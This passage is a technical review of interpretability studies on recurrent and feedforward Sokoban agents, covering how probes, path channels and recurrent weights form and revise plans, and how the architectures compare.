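The F1 scores for steps where cycles start overlap with those for matched steps, although the averages differ by 17 points on hard levels. Many poor plans are not followed by a cycle, and some cycles start from fairly good plans, so an observer could not use the F1 score to predict reliably whether the agent was about to pace. The agent could not use the score either, because it depends on moves the agent has yet to make. If the agent does respond to the quality of its plan, it must use some other sign, such as a gap in a box's route.

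Taufeeque's group also trained a linear probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Although the probe received activations from the whole board, its F1 was only 31.0%. A probe that always answered "yes" would score 12.8%. Such a probe would have 100% recall and precision equal to the share of steps in cycles, so its F1 implies that about 7% of steps were in cycles.

The team concluded that DRC(3,3) does not represent whether it is in a cycle. But the probe's training data left out the first five steps of every episode, when most cycles start, so it learned mainly from later cycles, which may have different causes. The probe was also linear, so its low score does not rule out a nonlinear representation.

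Even if the conclusion is right, it is only weak evidence against pacing. An agent could learn to make harmless moves while its plan is incomplete without recording that it is walking in a circle. A probe for whether the agent is *about to* start a cycle would be more informative, because that decision has to depend on the network's state or the board.

Some cycles clearly have a simpler explanation. In the level with two equally good paths to a single box, the agent's detour of three steps out and back counts as a cycle because the player returns to its starting square without touching the box. But during the three steps out, the agent-direction probe shows a path growing from the player towards the box and reaching it just before the player turns round. The agent seems to have set out before its path was complete and then switched to the other path.

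This example is a problem for the thinking-step tests because thinking steps would probably remove such a detour too. An agent with time to settle on a path before it moves has no need to turn back. If a cycle disappears, this therefore shows that the agent had not finished planning when it set out, but not that it walked in a circle *in order to* finish. Both kinds of cycle also start from a poor plan and occur early in the episode.

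The retraining experiment separates the two explanations better. Idling does not help an agent that sets out on an unfinished path get where it is going, so such an agent would start using the idle action only if it gained something by waiting. The agent replaced cycles with idle steps, which suggests that waiting itself helps the network, although training might also have taught it to wait instead of setting out too early. Either way, the agent learned to use steps for computation when it had the option to idle. It remains unclear how many of the 13,702 cycles of the original agent, which lacked that option, were deliberate in this sense.

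### Why a network without memory gains nothing

A ResNet carries no state between moves, so s drops out of the condition given earlier. When the player returns to its starting square with every box in place, the network assigns the same probability to each move as before. The condition for a worthwhile cycle becomes

γᴺ V(x) − 0.1 (1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) > V(x)

which holds only if V(x) is below −0.1/(1 − γ), or about −3.3. That is the value of paying the step penalty for ever and never gaining anything. An agent that expects to do better than this always loses by walking in a circle.

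If the agent always takes the most probable move, a single completed cycle traps it, because it will make the same moves from the same board until the episode ends. If it samples moves according to their probabilities, it can leave the cycle, but only by chance. For example, if each of the four moves in a cycle has a probability of 90%, the agent completes the cycle with a probability of 66% each time it reaches the starting square. On average it goes round 1.9 times before it leaves, with a plan no better than at the start.

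Taufeeque and colleagues therefore state that their ResNet cannot exhibit pacing. A ResNet cannot gain time by pacing, but it can still walk in a circle by mistake. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that the ResNet "almost never" performs cycles, but they gave no count.

They used that observation to defend the pacing explanation. They argued that the same amount of training was enough to remove cycles from the ResNet, so it should also have removed them from the DRC if cycles did serious harm there. But the comparison is uneven, because a cycle can make the ResNet fail the whole level, whereas a four-move detour in the small two-box level lowers the score of a DRC that would have succeeded anyway by about 1.1 points out of 6.3. Training penalizes the first mistake much more than the second, so some useless cycles could survive in the DRC. The team made the weaker claim that training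 would *probably* have removed moderately harmful cycles too.

Memory doesn't guarantee that the DRC escapes a loop either. In one medium training level, DRC(3,3) pushes a box onto a target, takes it off to make room for another box, then takes that one off too, and so on indefinitely. This differs from pacing because the agent moves boxes and loses a point each time it takes one off its target. The network's state can change between rounds, but in this level no such change breaks the loop.

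Counting the ResNet's cycles on the medium levels would help estimate how many of the DRC's cycles are accidental, because cycles gain the ResNet nothing and so are all mistakes. If the ResNet made 2,000 cycles where the DRC made 13,702, for instance, a similar number of the DRC's cycles might be mistakes too. This would probably be an underestimate. The ResNet computes the same output each time it sees the same board, so it is less likely to make the kind of detour that occurs in the level with two equal paths. Training has also discouraged cycles more strongly in the ResNet. FAR.AI has released its trained networks, so other researchers could make the count without training anything.

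## How the weights build a plan

Probes and edits don't explain how a network produces its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues explain a large part of how FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) does so in their paper on path channels, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that paper, goes through the mechanism channel by channel, and most of the numbers below come from it.

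The team inspected individual channels and weights and guessed what each one did. They tested each guess by changing or removing that channel or weight and observing the effect on the plan or the agent's play.

### Which channels hold the plan

The DRC's three layers output 96 channels, 32 per layer. The team examined all of them and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Channels | What activity at a square means |
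|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The player will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next move, at the player's square | 4 | The player is about to move in the channel's direction |
| Next move, over the whole board | 4 | The same, repeated on every square |
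| Objects | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 *path channels*. Some of them mark a square with a strongly negative value, others with a positive one. According to the paper's list of offsets, the maps of 71 of the 96 channels are shifted at least one square from the squares they describe. The encoder's 4×4 filters have no central square, which may cause some of this shift.

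To check the labels, the team used linear regression to predict each channel's activity at a square. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activity when the regression used both the square's current contents and the future moves there, compared with 21% when it used the current contents alone. For the unlabelled channels, adding future moves raised the average correlation from 16% to 40%, so some of these may also carry part of the plan.

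The path channels also cover different time ranges: *short-term* channels mark moves up to about ten steps away, and *long-term* channels mark moves roughly ten to fifty steps away. This matters when boxes leave the same square twice in different directions. In the small two-box level, the player pushes the first box up from its square early on, then pushes it to the right from the same square on the seventeenth and last move. The probes' map can hold only "up" for that square, but this DRC could hold "up" in a short-term channel and "right" in a long-term one.

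Taufeeque's group observed such a handover on ordinary levels. While a short-term "right" channel is active at a square, it suppresses the short-term "down" channel there. After the player pushes the box right, the suppression ends and the "down" stored in a long-term channel moves into the short-term one. The network therefore stores more about the order of moves than the probes' maps show.

The team also tested which channels carry information from earlier moves. At each move, they replaced the stored values of some channels with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. On medium levels, replacing the values in the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while replacing those in the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Replacing a random selection of 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels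 does not explain the difference. The DRC therefore relies on a plan it made earlier, but the result doesn't show how well it could have played if it had been trained without memory.

The cell state c matters less than the output h, even though an LSTM is designed to use c as its memory. Replacing c with its average value at the start of every move lowered the solve rate by 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by less than 3%, while doing it to h, or to any of the other gates, left the agent unable to solve any levels. Most of the plan therefore seems to pass from tick to tick through h and the weights applied to it.

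### How a path grows

A path begins with the encoder. The encoder is linear, so the team could combine it with the weights leading into a gate to get one 9×9 filter from the picture to that gate. For the "right" channels, these filters activate squares to the right of a box or the player and squares to the left of a target, so the network starts a path from both ends.

Blocks of 3×3 weights between the path channels, which the team calls *plan extension kernels*, then lengthen these pieces. A box that moves right off one square arrives at the next, so a forward kernel copies "right" one square to the right. The box must also have come from somewhere, so a backward kernel copies "right" one square to the left. Other kernels turn the path by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's.

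Let R(x, y) be the activity of a "right" channel at column x and row y, and D(x, y) that of a "down" channel, with rows counted from the top. Ignoring the gates and the other two directions, one update is roughly

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + a[R(x−1, y) + R(x+1, y)] + b[D(x, y−1) + D(x+1, y)] − c·D(x, y) − S(x, y)

This formula condenses the paper's description and leaves out much of the real computation. The terms with a extend the path in a straight line, and those with b add a turn. Because a is larger than b, paths run straight until something stops them. The term with c makes the two directions compete at the same square. The network derives the stop signal S from its map of objects and from the encoder. Without S, the path would continue past targets and into walls.

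The maps below sketch how this works for one box in an open room. The box is on the square marked +, where "right" and "down" are both active, and T marks the target.

```
started      extended     settled
########     ########     ########
#······#     #······#     #······#
#·+→···#     #·+→→↓·#     #·↓····#
#·↓··↓·#     #·↓··↓·#     #·↓····#
#···→T·#     #·→→→T·#     #·→→→T·#
#······#     #······#     #······#
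########     ########     ########
```

When two routes are equally short, both grow at once and conflict at the box's square. Each direction's channel strengthens itself there and weakens the others, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. Taufeeque's group calls this mechanism *winner-takes-all*. In their example, parts of both routes were visible at the second tick. "Down" won at the box's square at the sixth tick, because the "down" channel strengthens itself slightly more than the "right" channel does. The network continued to extend the path until the eighth tick. When the team set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

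Only short-term channels compete in this way. If long-term channels did too, the network could not store "right" for later on a square where "up" comes first.

### How the network abandons a dead end

The same kernels can also erase a path, because they copy negative values as well as positive ones. If the stop signal makes R negative at a wall, the term a·R(x+1, y) lowers the activity of the square before the wall. Each later update lowers the activity one square further back along the path.

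Taufeeque and colleagues traced a plan as it formed in a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, because straight extension has the larger weights, then turned at a wall and ran into another wall. By the 17th tick, a strong negative value had appeared at that second wall. It spread back to the junction and weakened the straight direction there, so the other branch could grow. By the 29th tick, that branch had joined the path coming from the box.

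When the team forced the values at the wall to be positive, the planned path went straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels where part of the plan had suddenly faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The team suggests that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as settling conflicts between directions. Backtracking therefore explains most of the sudden fading in the distant part of the plan, but perhaps only half of it in the near part.

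### From the plan to the next move

The agent channels copy the routes in the box channels, shifted by one square. To push a box down, for instance, the player has to stand on the square above it, so "agent down" copies "box down" one square higher. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which add the player's walk to the box.

Four more channels, one per direction, isolate the arrow on the player's square at the second tick. Another four use pooling to spread the result over the whole board, and the network's final stage reads the move from these channels after the third tick.

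The team tested these labels by editing the channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action. The scores appear to use the best-case measure from their probe study, which counts a success if any of the alternative directions works.

| Edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
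| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, from the earlier study | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, from the earlier study | 20.7% |

The first two scores are the least surprising, since these channels are almost the network's output. The box channels are only slightly better than the box probe, and the confidence intervals overlap. The agent channels are much better than the agent probe but still fail almost half the time. The team explains that these channels affect the next move only when the player is not pushing a box, and they did not exclude the other cases. This may also partly explain why edits with their agent probe so rarely worked.

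### Single channels compared with probes

The DRC is unusually easy to analyze because single channels often have a clear meaning. In many networks, a single unit responds to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, hoping that each feature has one meaning.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried this in their probe study and found that it did not help. Every interpretable feature from the autoencoders was already present in a single channel, and the channel usually had a similar or better F1 score. The table shows the scores for three of the four possible next moves.

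| Next move | Single channel | Autoencoder feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 88.7% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

A probe that combines all the channels of the layer is at most about three points better than the best single channel. Single channels also work well for some objects. One marks the targets with an F1 of 97.8%, compared with 98.0% for the matching autoencoder feature. The channels in the table are also the ones that the later study identified as spreading the next move over the whole board.

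Taufeeque's group reports no such scores for single channels of their ResNet. Their best probe on a whole layer reached only 63.9% for box directions, so no single channel in the ResNet is likely to give a complete box map.

### What remains unexplained

The account best explains the route of a single box and is weakest on how the boxes affect one another. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. The team cannot explain how the network decides when to switch, and this decision is the only hard part of the small two-box level.

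Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change the network's plan. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares, and the team does not know why.

The extension kernels look clean when the team averages them over many channels, but most of the individual kernels they show for "box down" do not have the ideal pattern. The average may capture what the kernels do together, or it may hide other functions that some of them have.

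The main mechanisms seem to recur across training runs. The team trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random seeds and labelled their channels automatically. Each had 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The labelling method is imperfect, however, with an F1 of 73.7% against the team's hand-assigned labels for the original network.

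### Is this search?

The team has changed its claims about the algorithm since the probe study, where it concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search. The team based this conclusion partly on finding that the number of thinking steps a level needed had little relation to the number of positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

The subtitle of *Interpreting learned search* claims a "transition model and value function", meaning a representation of what each move does and a measure of how good a plan is. The abstract of the ICLR paper claims much less. It mentions only part of a transition model and no value function. The team's ICLR slides fall in between, claiming a transition model and "sort of a value function".

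The evidence for a partial transition model is good. The extension kernels move activity to the square where a push would take the box, and stop signals keep most paths out of walls. The model is partial because it describes how one box moves but does not produce the full board state after each push.

The strength of the activity in the path channels decides which route survives. This is the basis for saying that the network has a value function, but the strength does not measure how much reward a route will bring. The team built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both routes drawn except for their last two squares. The network chose the longer route because that route's activity was stronger when it reached the target. It chose the shorter route when the longer one was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two.

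The network favours the route that connects soonest and most strongly. From a normal start, this is usually the shortest route, because paths grow about one square per layer. Training penalised the agent for every step, and it can save steps this way without comparing route lengths.

The later work shows that the network can represent two routes for one box at once and selects between them, which the probe study had not found. It does not show that the network predicts and compares outcomes, which the team's definition of search also requires. The process is search if the strength of a path counts as an evaluation. Otherwise, it is closer to a race between paths.

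This also affects the claim, in both *Interpreting learned search* and the slides, that the DRC is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself optimises for some goal. The slides define optimisation as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The DRC does this for a single box's routes, but the team has not shown that it compares complete solutions to a level.

### Playing on larger boards

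If the network builds paths by repeating a local rule, it should also be able to build them on larger boards than it trained on. The convolutional layers accept a board of any size, but the final stage requires exactly 10×10 squares. In the probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with linear probes that predict the next move from each square of layer 3. They combined the predictions across the board, mainly by averaging them. The replacement has 135 parameters instead of about 800,000, and it chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

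They tested the modified network on levels from a public collection by Borgar Þorsteinsson, with up to 1,000 steps per level.

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| Neither side over 10 squares | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side over 10 squares | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides over 10 squares | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels, and one of them required 128 thinking steps. Size is only one reason for the failures, since people designed these levels and many are hard in other ways. The network solved 87% of a set made for children, but none of the 40 levels in the Nabokosmos set, which all fit within 10×10 squares. Mistakes in the replacement stage probably also lowered the results.

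Zig-zag levels isolate the effect of distance because they are simple but require a long route. The player has to push boxes through a series of long vertical lanes. The DRC solved these levels up to 15×15 squares but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

According to the later study, the network failed because activity in the path channels weakens as a path gets longer, and on a 10×10 board the weights never had to sustain it over such distances. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, which it had failed before. A factor of 1.4 was too high for the 40×40 level, because the plan got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack.

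The team's diagnosis led to a working repair, which is good evidence that they understand the mechanism. However, the repair strengthened all the recurrent weights. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so other channels must also help to sustain long paths.

### One kernel for many ticks

The explanation of the DRC is manageable partly because the network reuses the same three sets of recurrent weights. Once the team understands an extension kernel, the same explanation applies at every tick and every square, for a path of any length.

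FAR.AI's ResNet also reuses each filter across the board, but each of its 27 convolutions has its own weights. Training could have produced a similar extension kernel in every block, but the design doesn't require it, so an explanation of the third block might not apply to the fourth.

The channels in this ResNet don't need to keep their meanings either. Each block begins with a convolution that no skip connection bypasses, and this convolution can rearrange what the channels hold. "Box right" could be in one channel in the third block and in another, or spread over several, in the fourth. In the 24-block ResNet of Bush and colleagues, a skip connection runs past the convolutions of every block, so a channel could more easily keep its meaning throughout, and that network may be the better place to look for path channels.

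A channel can mean different things at different ticks, even though the network uses the same weights at each one. In FAR.AI's DRC, one channel marks the player's square at the first tick of a move and signals "left" over the whole board at the third. The network can reuse the channel because its state differs from tick to tick. But each move has only three ticks to check, and the pattern repeats at the next move.

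Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only the DRC, and they acknowledge that a convolutional ResNet may learn a different algorithm. Neither of the two main studies explains how the weights of its ResNet build a plan. A first step would be to apply the automatic labelling method from the extra training runs to each block of a ResNet, to see whether single channels predict future pushes and keep the same meaning from block to block.

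### Look-ahead in a feedforward chess network

Researchers have traced look-ahead through parts of the feedforward network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search. Without the search, the network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies a transformer version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. This version represents each of the 64 squares separately and receives only the current position, so it has no memory between moves.

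Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested this network on tactical puzzles in which the best move is hard to find without considering later ones. They used *activation patching*, which replaces some activations from one position with those from a slightly altered position and measures the effect on the output. According to the summary in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), patching activations at the target squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. The team also found that removing a single attention entry, a number that controls how much information one square receives from another, greatly reduced the odds of the correct move.

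A network therefore does not need memory between moves to represent future moves and use them. An important difference from a Sokoban ResNet is that attention can connect distant squares in a single layer, whereas a small convolution has to pass information from square to square. The chess work also explains less than the account of the DRC, because it identifies components that carry information about a few future moves but not a general procedure by which the weights produce a long plan.

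*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats these analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, where the network gives the correct move only a residual probability. It tests whether look-ahead fails on these puzzles or works normally and is then overruled. According to its subtitle, "learned priors override look-ahead", which means that the network's general preferences among moves can outweigh what it has found by looking ahead.

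## Which difference between the networks matters

The chess network looks ahead without any memory between moves, but it differs from a DRC in almost every other respect. Comparing recurrent and feedforward agents within Sokoban also involves several differences at once, any of which could affect how legible a plan is. A DRC carries a memory from move to move, runs the same layers several times per move, and keeps its memory in a grid shaped like the board. The DRCs and ResNets in the two main studies also differ in size and playing strength.

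Some networks have only a few of these properties, which helps to separate the effects of each property. One is the value iteration network (VIN), which DeepMind used for comparison. It repeats a small convolutional step modelled on value iteration, a textbook planning method.

| Network | Memory between moves | Layers × passes per move | Board-shaped activations | Weights in those layers | Unfiltered levels solved | Where probes read box routes |
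|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), FAR.AI | yes | 3 × 3 | yes | 0.45M | 99.3% (2B steps) | three layers joined |
| DRC(3,3), symbolic input | yes | 3 × 3 | yes | 0.45M | 97.3% (250M) | every layer |
| DRC(1,1), FAR.AI | yes | 1 × 1 | yes | 0.15M | no figure (2B) | its one layer |
| DRC(1,9), symbolic input | yes | 1 × 9 | yes | 0.15M | 84.9% (100M) | its one layer |
| DRC(9,1), symbolic input | yes | 9 × 1 | yes | 1.34M | 94.2% (100M) | layers 6 to 8 |
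| Flat LSTM, DeepMind | yes | 3 × 3 | no | 1.4M | 74% (1B) | no probes |
| DRC(1,1) with wiped memory, DeepMind | no | 1 × 1 | yes | 0.15M | about 95% (length not given) | no probes |
| VIN, DeepMind | no | 2 × varied | yes | under 0.06M | 56% (1B) | no probes |
| 9-block ResNet, FAR.AI | no | 27 × 1 | yes | 1.43M | 97.9% (2B) | all blocks joined |
| 24-block ResNet, symbolic input | no | 48 × 1 | yes | 0.44M | no figure (250M) | best near block 10 |

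The weight counts are estimates from the published layer sizes, excluding the encoder and the final stage. They assume that the networks with symbolic input use layers like FAR.AI's and that the 24-block ResNet has 3×3 filters.

Few of the findings about the DRC's plan refer to recurrence. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of eight findings on emergent planning in such agents. Only one, that probes can recover the plan from the cell states of ConvLSTM layers, requires a particular kind of network. Under the item on refinement, "equivalent stages of internal computation" can replace recurrent ticks, so the successive blocks of a ResNet would count. Bush and colleagues give at least some evidence from their ResNet for six of the seven items that don't require a ConvLSTM. In one level, for instance, the decoded routes grow forward from two boxes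 and backward from the targets. They do not discuss whether this network extends several partial plans in parallel, which is the seventh item.

### Memory without a board, and a board without memory

Memory alone does not make a network good at Sokoban. Guez and colleagues trained a flat LSTM with three layers and three passes per move, like DRC(3,3), but the memory in each layer was a plain list of 200 numbers. After 1 billion steps, it solved 74% of unfiltered levels. A plain convolutional network with neither memory nor skip connections solved 92%, and the ResNet solved 96%. However, the flat LSTM was also handicapped by a dense layer that compressed the encoded board from 3,200 numbers to 200 before the LSTM received it, which may have discarded details of the level.

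The flat LSTM that gained nothing from thinking steps was a smaller one, with one layer and one pass. Its closest counterpart, DRC(1,1), also has one layer and one pass but has a board-shaped memory, and it solves more levels when given thinking steps. This suggests that the layout of the memory affects whether a network can use those steps.

DRC(1,1) is still a limited planner. Its box F1 was 72.3%, well below the ResNet's. A figure caption in the study by Taufeeque and colleagues gives only 60%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. Extra thinking steps removed about 60% of DRC(1,1)'s early cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). The team infers that more of DRC(1,1)'s cycles are accidental. It may also need more thinking steps, since each one adds one layer application in DRC(1,1) and nine in DRC(3,3).

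Thinking steps make DRC(1,1) less greedy. It places the first three boxes later but finishes the level sooner. However, thinking steps do not seem to help it find longer solutions. Levels that DRC(3,3) needs more thinking steps to solve tend to have longer optimal solutions, but for DRC(1,1), the average solution length is the same however many steps it needs.

The DRC(1,1) with wiped memory that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels has the opposite combination. It solved around 95% of the easy levels, surprisingly close to the ResNet's 96%. Judging by the filter sizes, the activations at each square depend on a patch only about five squares across, so a long route cannot form in these activations. Only the final stage combines information from the whole board.

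So a network can solve most easy levels even if it can't lay out long routes in its convolutional layers, and a high solve rate on those levels is weak evidence of a plan. The medium levels are more informative because the wiped DRC(1,1) failed each of them ten times. FAR.AI's ResNet solves 59.4% of them, so it probably computes something that the wiped network could not. Some of that success may be due to chance in which levels were selected, since a second wiped network trained from another random seed would probably solve some of them too.

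### Nine layers, arranged differently

DRC(1,9), DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) all apply nine ConvLSTM layers per move. DRC(1,9) uses one set of weights nine times, while DRC(9,1) has nine sets and uses each once. Bush and colleagues trained one of each for 100 million steps.

DRC(1,9) has a readable plan by most of the tests that the team ran on DRC(3,3). One-square probes read it well, and widening the patch to 3×3 adds little. Edits meant to redirect the agent's path are very successful, and edits meant to redirect a box are somewhat less successful but clearly better than random ones. The probes' F1 also rises over the 45 extra ticks that five thinking steps provide. But the network solves only 84.9% of unseen levels, and the thinking steps let it solve just 0.8% more medium levels. That is a net gain of eight levels if the test used 1,000, as it did for DRC(3,3).

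Bush and colleagues found that, over the first 50 million steps of DRC(3,3)'s training, how well probes could read the plan correlated strongly with how many extra levels the agent solved with thinking steps. In DRC(1,9), by contrast, the plan becomes more readable during thinking steps but the agent hardly plays better. This can happen because the probes' F1 can be high even when the agent settles firmly on a losing plan and then follows it.

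Strong play does not require repeated passes within a move. DRC(9,1), which makes one pass per move, solves 94.2% of unseen levels. It gains 5.3% on medium levels from five thinking steps, although these add 45 layer applications, the same number as in DRC(1,9). Guez and colleagues had also found that repeating a single layer worked less well than stacking several. Their DRC(9,1) learned slowly at first but caught up with DRC(3,3). When they trained both directly on medium levels for 1 billion steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94% of them and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%.

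DRC(1,9) may do badly because it has few weights rather than because it reuses them. Its recurrent layer has about a ninth as many weights as the nine layers of DRC(9,1). Tripling its channels would make the weight counts about equal, but it would also multiply the computation per move by nine. At equal depth, a network that reuses its weights can match the weight count or the computation of one that doesn't, but not both. A fair test of weight sharing therefore needs two comparisons, one at equal weight count and one at equal computation.

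Repeated passes may still help a plan form quickly. In the levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, DRC(9,1) takes more moves to form a plan than the other two networks, possibly because only a few of its layers hold the box routes. If each of those layers extends a route by about one square, the route grows about three squares per move, whereas the single layer of DRC(1,9) can extend it nine times. This explanation is only a guess based on the mechanism in DRC(3,3), because nobody has traced the weights of either DRC(9,1) or DRC(1,9).

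### Does a board-shaped memory make the plan readable?

One hypothesis is that plans are readable square by square because the activations have the shape of the board. It fits every network in the table that has probe results, recurrent or not. Bush and colleagues report that the plan seems local to each square in the 24-block ResNet too.

The design gives a reason to expect this, since a convolution applies the same weights at every square. The network therefore tends to encode an arrow the same way everywhere, as a one-square probe requires. The design doesn't guarantee that the network encodes each arrow at the right square, and many channels of FAR.AI's DRC are displaced by a square or more. But the displacement is the same all over the board, so it is easy to correct.

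The table has no counterexample because the only network without a board-shaped memory, the flat LSTM, has no published probe results. Its memory isn't divided into squares, so instead of a one-square probe, an experimenter would have to train a separate classifier for each board square, with the whole memory as input. If these classifiers could read the routes, the board shape would only make a plan easier to detect. If they failed, a network might need a board-shaped memory to form a plan, or the flat LSTM might be too weak a player to have one.

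Work on other games suggests that a board-shaped network is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of representation. Transformers trained on Othello transcripts receive only a list of moves, yet a linear probe can read the contents of each square from their activations. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes this earlier result and reports a different one for Sudoku, where the transformer's representation follows the structure of the puzzle's constraints instead of having one feature per cell. How a network arranges its information therefore depends partly on the task. However, both results concern the current state of the board, while a plan is a prediction about later states.

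In a closer case, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a game in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts give chase. The network's memory had the shape of the maze, but probing gave little evidence of the agent-direction labels that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, the team found a modified label that the probes could decode. A Sokoban level changes only when the player moves, so an agent can plan its whole route in advance. In Mini PacMan the ghosts also move, so a long route would soon be out of date. A board-shaped memory can hold a long plan, but the game also has to make such a plan useful.

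### Does weight sharing keep the plan in one place?

A second hypothesis is that reusing the same weights keeps the plan in the same part of the network. If a layer runs repeatedly on its own output, its channels must keep much of their meaning from one pass to the next. In a network whose layers each run once per move, some layers can hold the plan while others do something else.

DRC(9,1) is the most informative case because it has both a memory and nine different layers. Probes succeed only in layers 6 to 9, which suggests that memory is not enough to make the plan readable throughout the network. The box routes appear before the agent's path, as in the 24-block ResNet.

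The two networks also resemble each other in where edits work. In DRC(9,1), box edits are much more successful at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes are slightly more accurate at layer 8. Edits to the agent's path work better in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network represents its box routes accurately in several layers but changes them in only one. In the ResNet, too, box edits stop working at an earlier layer than edits to the agent's path.

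These results only partly support the hypothesis, because DRC(9,1) and DRC(3,3) differ in two ways. DRC(3,3) repeats its layers, and it also has only three of them to divide the computation among. Testing a DRC(3,1), which has three layers and one pass, would help separate the two effects. If all three layers were readable, the small number of layers would be enough to explain the difference. If only the last one or two were readable, repetition would be the more likely cause.

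The published probes also don't show that the plan stays in the same channels from layer to layer, because the team trained a new probe for each layer. Probes can read the plan from two layers even if the layers' channels mean different things. Training a probe on one layer and applying it unchanged to the next would test this. The 24-block ResNet might do well even without shared weights, because it has skip connections, which a DRC lacks between its layers.

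### Size, training and skill

Several other differences could account for part of these results.

Size is probably the least troublesome difference. The layers of DRC(9,1) have nearly as many weights as those of FAR.AI's ResNet, and the layers of DRC(3,3) may have about as many as those of the 24-block ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues say DRC(1,1) plays worse than their ResNet because it has fewer parameters. But DRC(3,3) has fewer than half as many parameters as that ResNet and plays better, so parameter count cannot be the whole explanation.

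Training length is a bigger problem, because the probed networks were trained for anywhere from 100 million to 2 billion steps. DRC(9,1) was among the least trained, and DeepMind's version of it learned slowly at first, so the probed network's lower layers might have become readable with more training. Bush and colleagues also trained the probes for DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) on only 500 episodes, compared with 3,000 for DRC(3,3).

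After 100 million steps of training, FAR.AI's ResNet solves 87.8% of unfiltered levels, fewer than DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) but more than DRC(1,9) at the same number of steps. The figures come from two laboratories with different training settings, so a gap of three points may mean little, but recurrence doesn't guarantee faster learning.

The networks also differ in input format. A network with symbolic input does not have to separate the colours of a picture, so it could start computing routes a little earlier. This matters when comparing the two ResNets block by block.

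The 24-block ResNet is the only probed network with layer normalisation, which could distort the results of edits. Each block adds normalised values to the activations it receives, so the activations may grow from block to block. An edit that adds a vector of fixed length would then be large relative to the activations in the first block and small relative to those in the last. This could partly explain why edits worked so well at the first block, even if the plan there is no easier to change. Scaling each edit to the typical size of the activations in its block would remove the problem.

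Other training choices may affect legibility as much as recurrence does. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied model-free agents that forage in a simulated world and found that recurrence, pruning and auxiliary losses (extra training targets) all significantly influenced both performance and interpretability. The Sokoban studies did not vary pruning or auxiliary losses.

### Matching the networks for skill

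Differences in skill are easier to remove, because the DRC should reach the ResNet's final skill level partway through training. FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) solves 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 66.6% after 500 million, while the ResNet finishes at 59.4%. The DRC should match that score at about 350 million steps if it improves linearly between those two points, or at about 270 million if it improves with the logarithm of the number of steps.

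Either way, the interpolated DRC has an average score of about 1.2 on medium levels, almost the same as the ResNet's 1.16. On unfiltered levels it solves about 97%, slightly below the ResNet's 97.9%. A checkpoint from this part of training would therefore closely match the final ResNet.

The DRC would already have learned to use extra time by then. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training and stopped growing by about 200 million. But the DRC's learning rate at the matching point is still about 85% of its starting value, while the ResNet's has fallen almost to zero. Performance also fluctuated a good deal during training. It would be better to choose the checkpoint by its measured solve rate than by its step number, or to train a new DRC on a shorter schedule that ends at the right level.

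If the DRC's probe scores fell to the ResNet's level at this checkpoint, its higher final scores would probably be due to better play. But if a single layer of the DRC still gave a clear map while the ResNet needed all its blocks, skill would not explain the difference.

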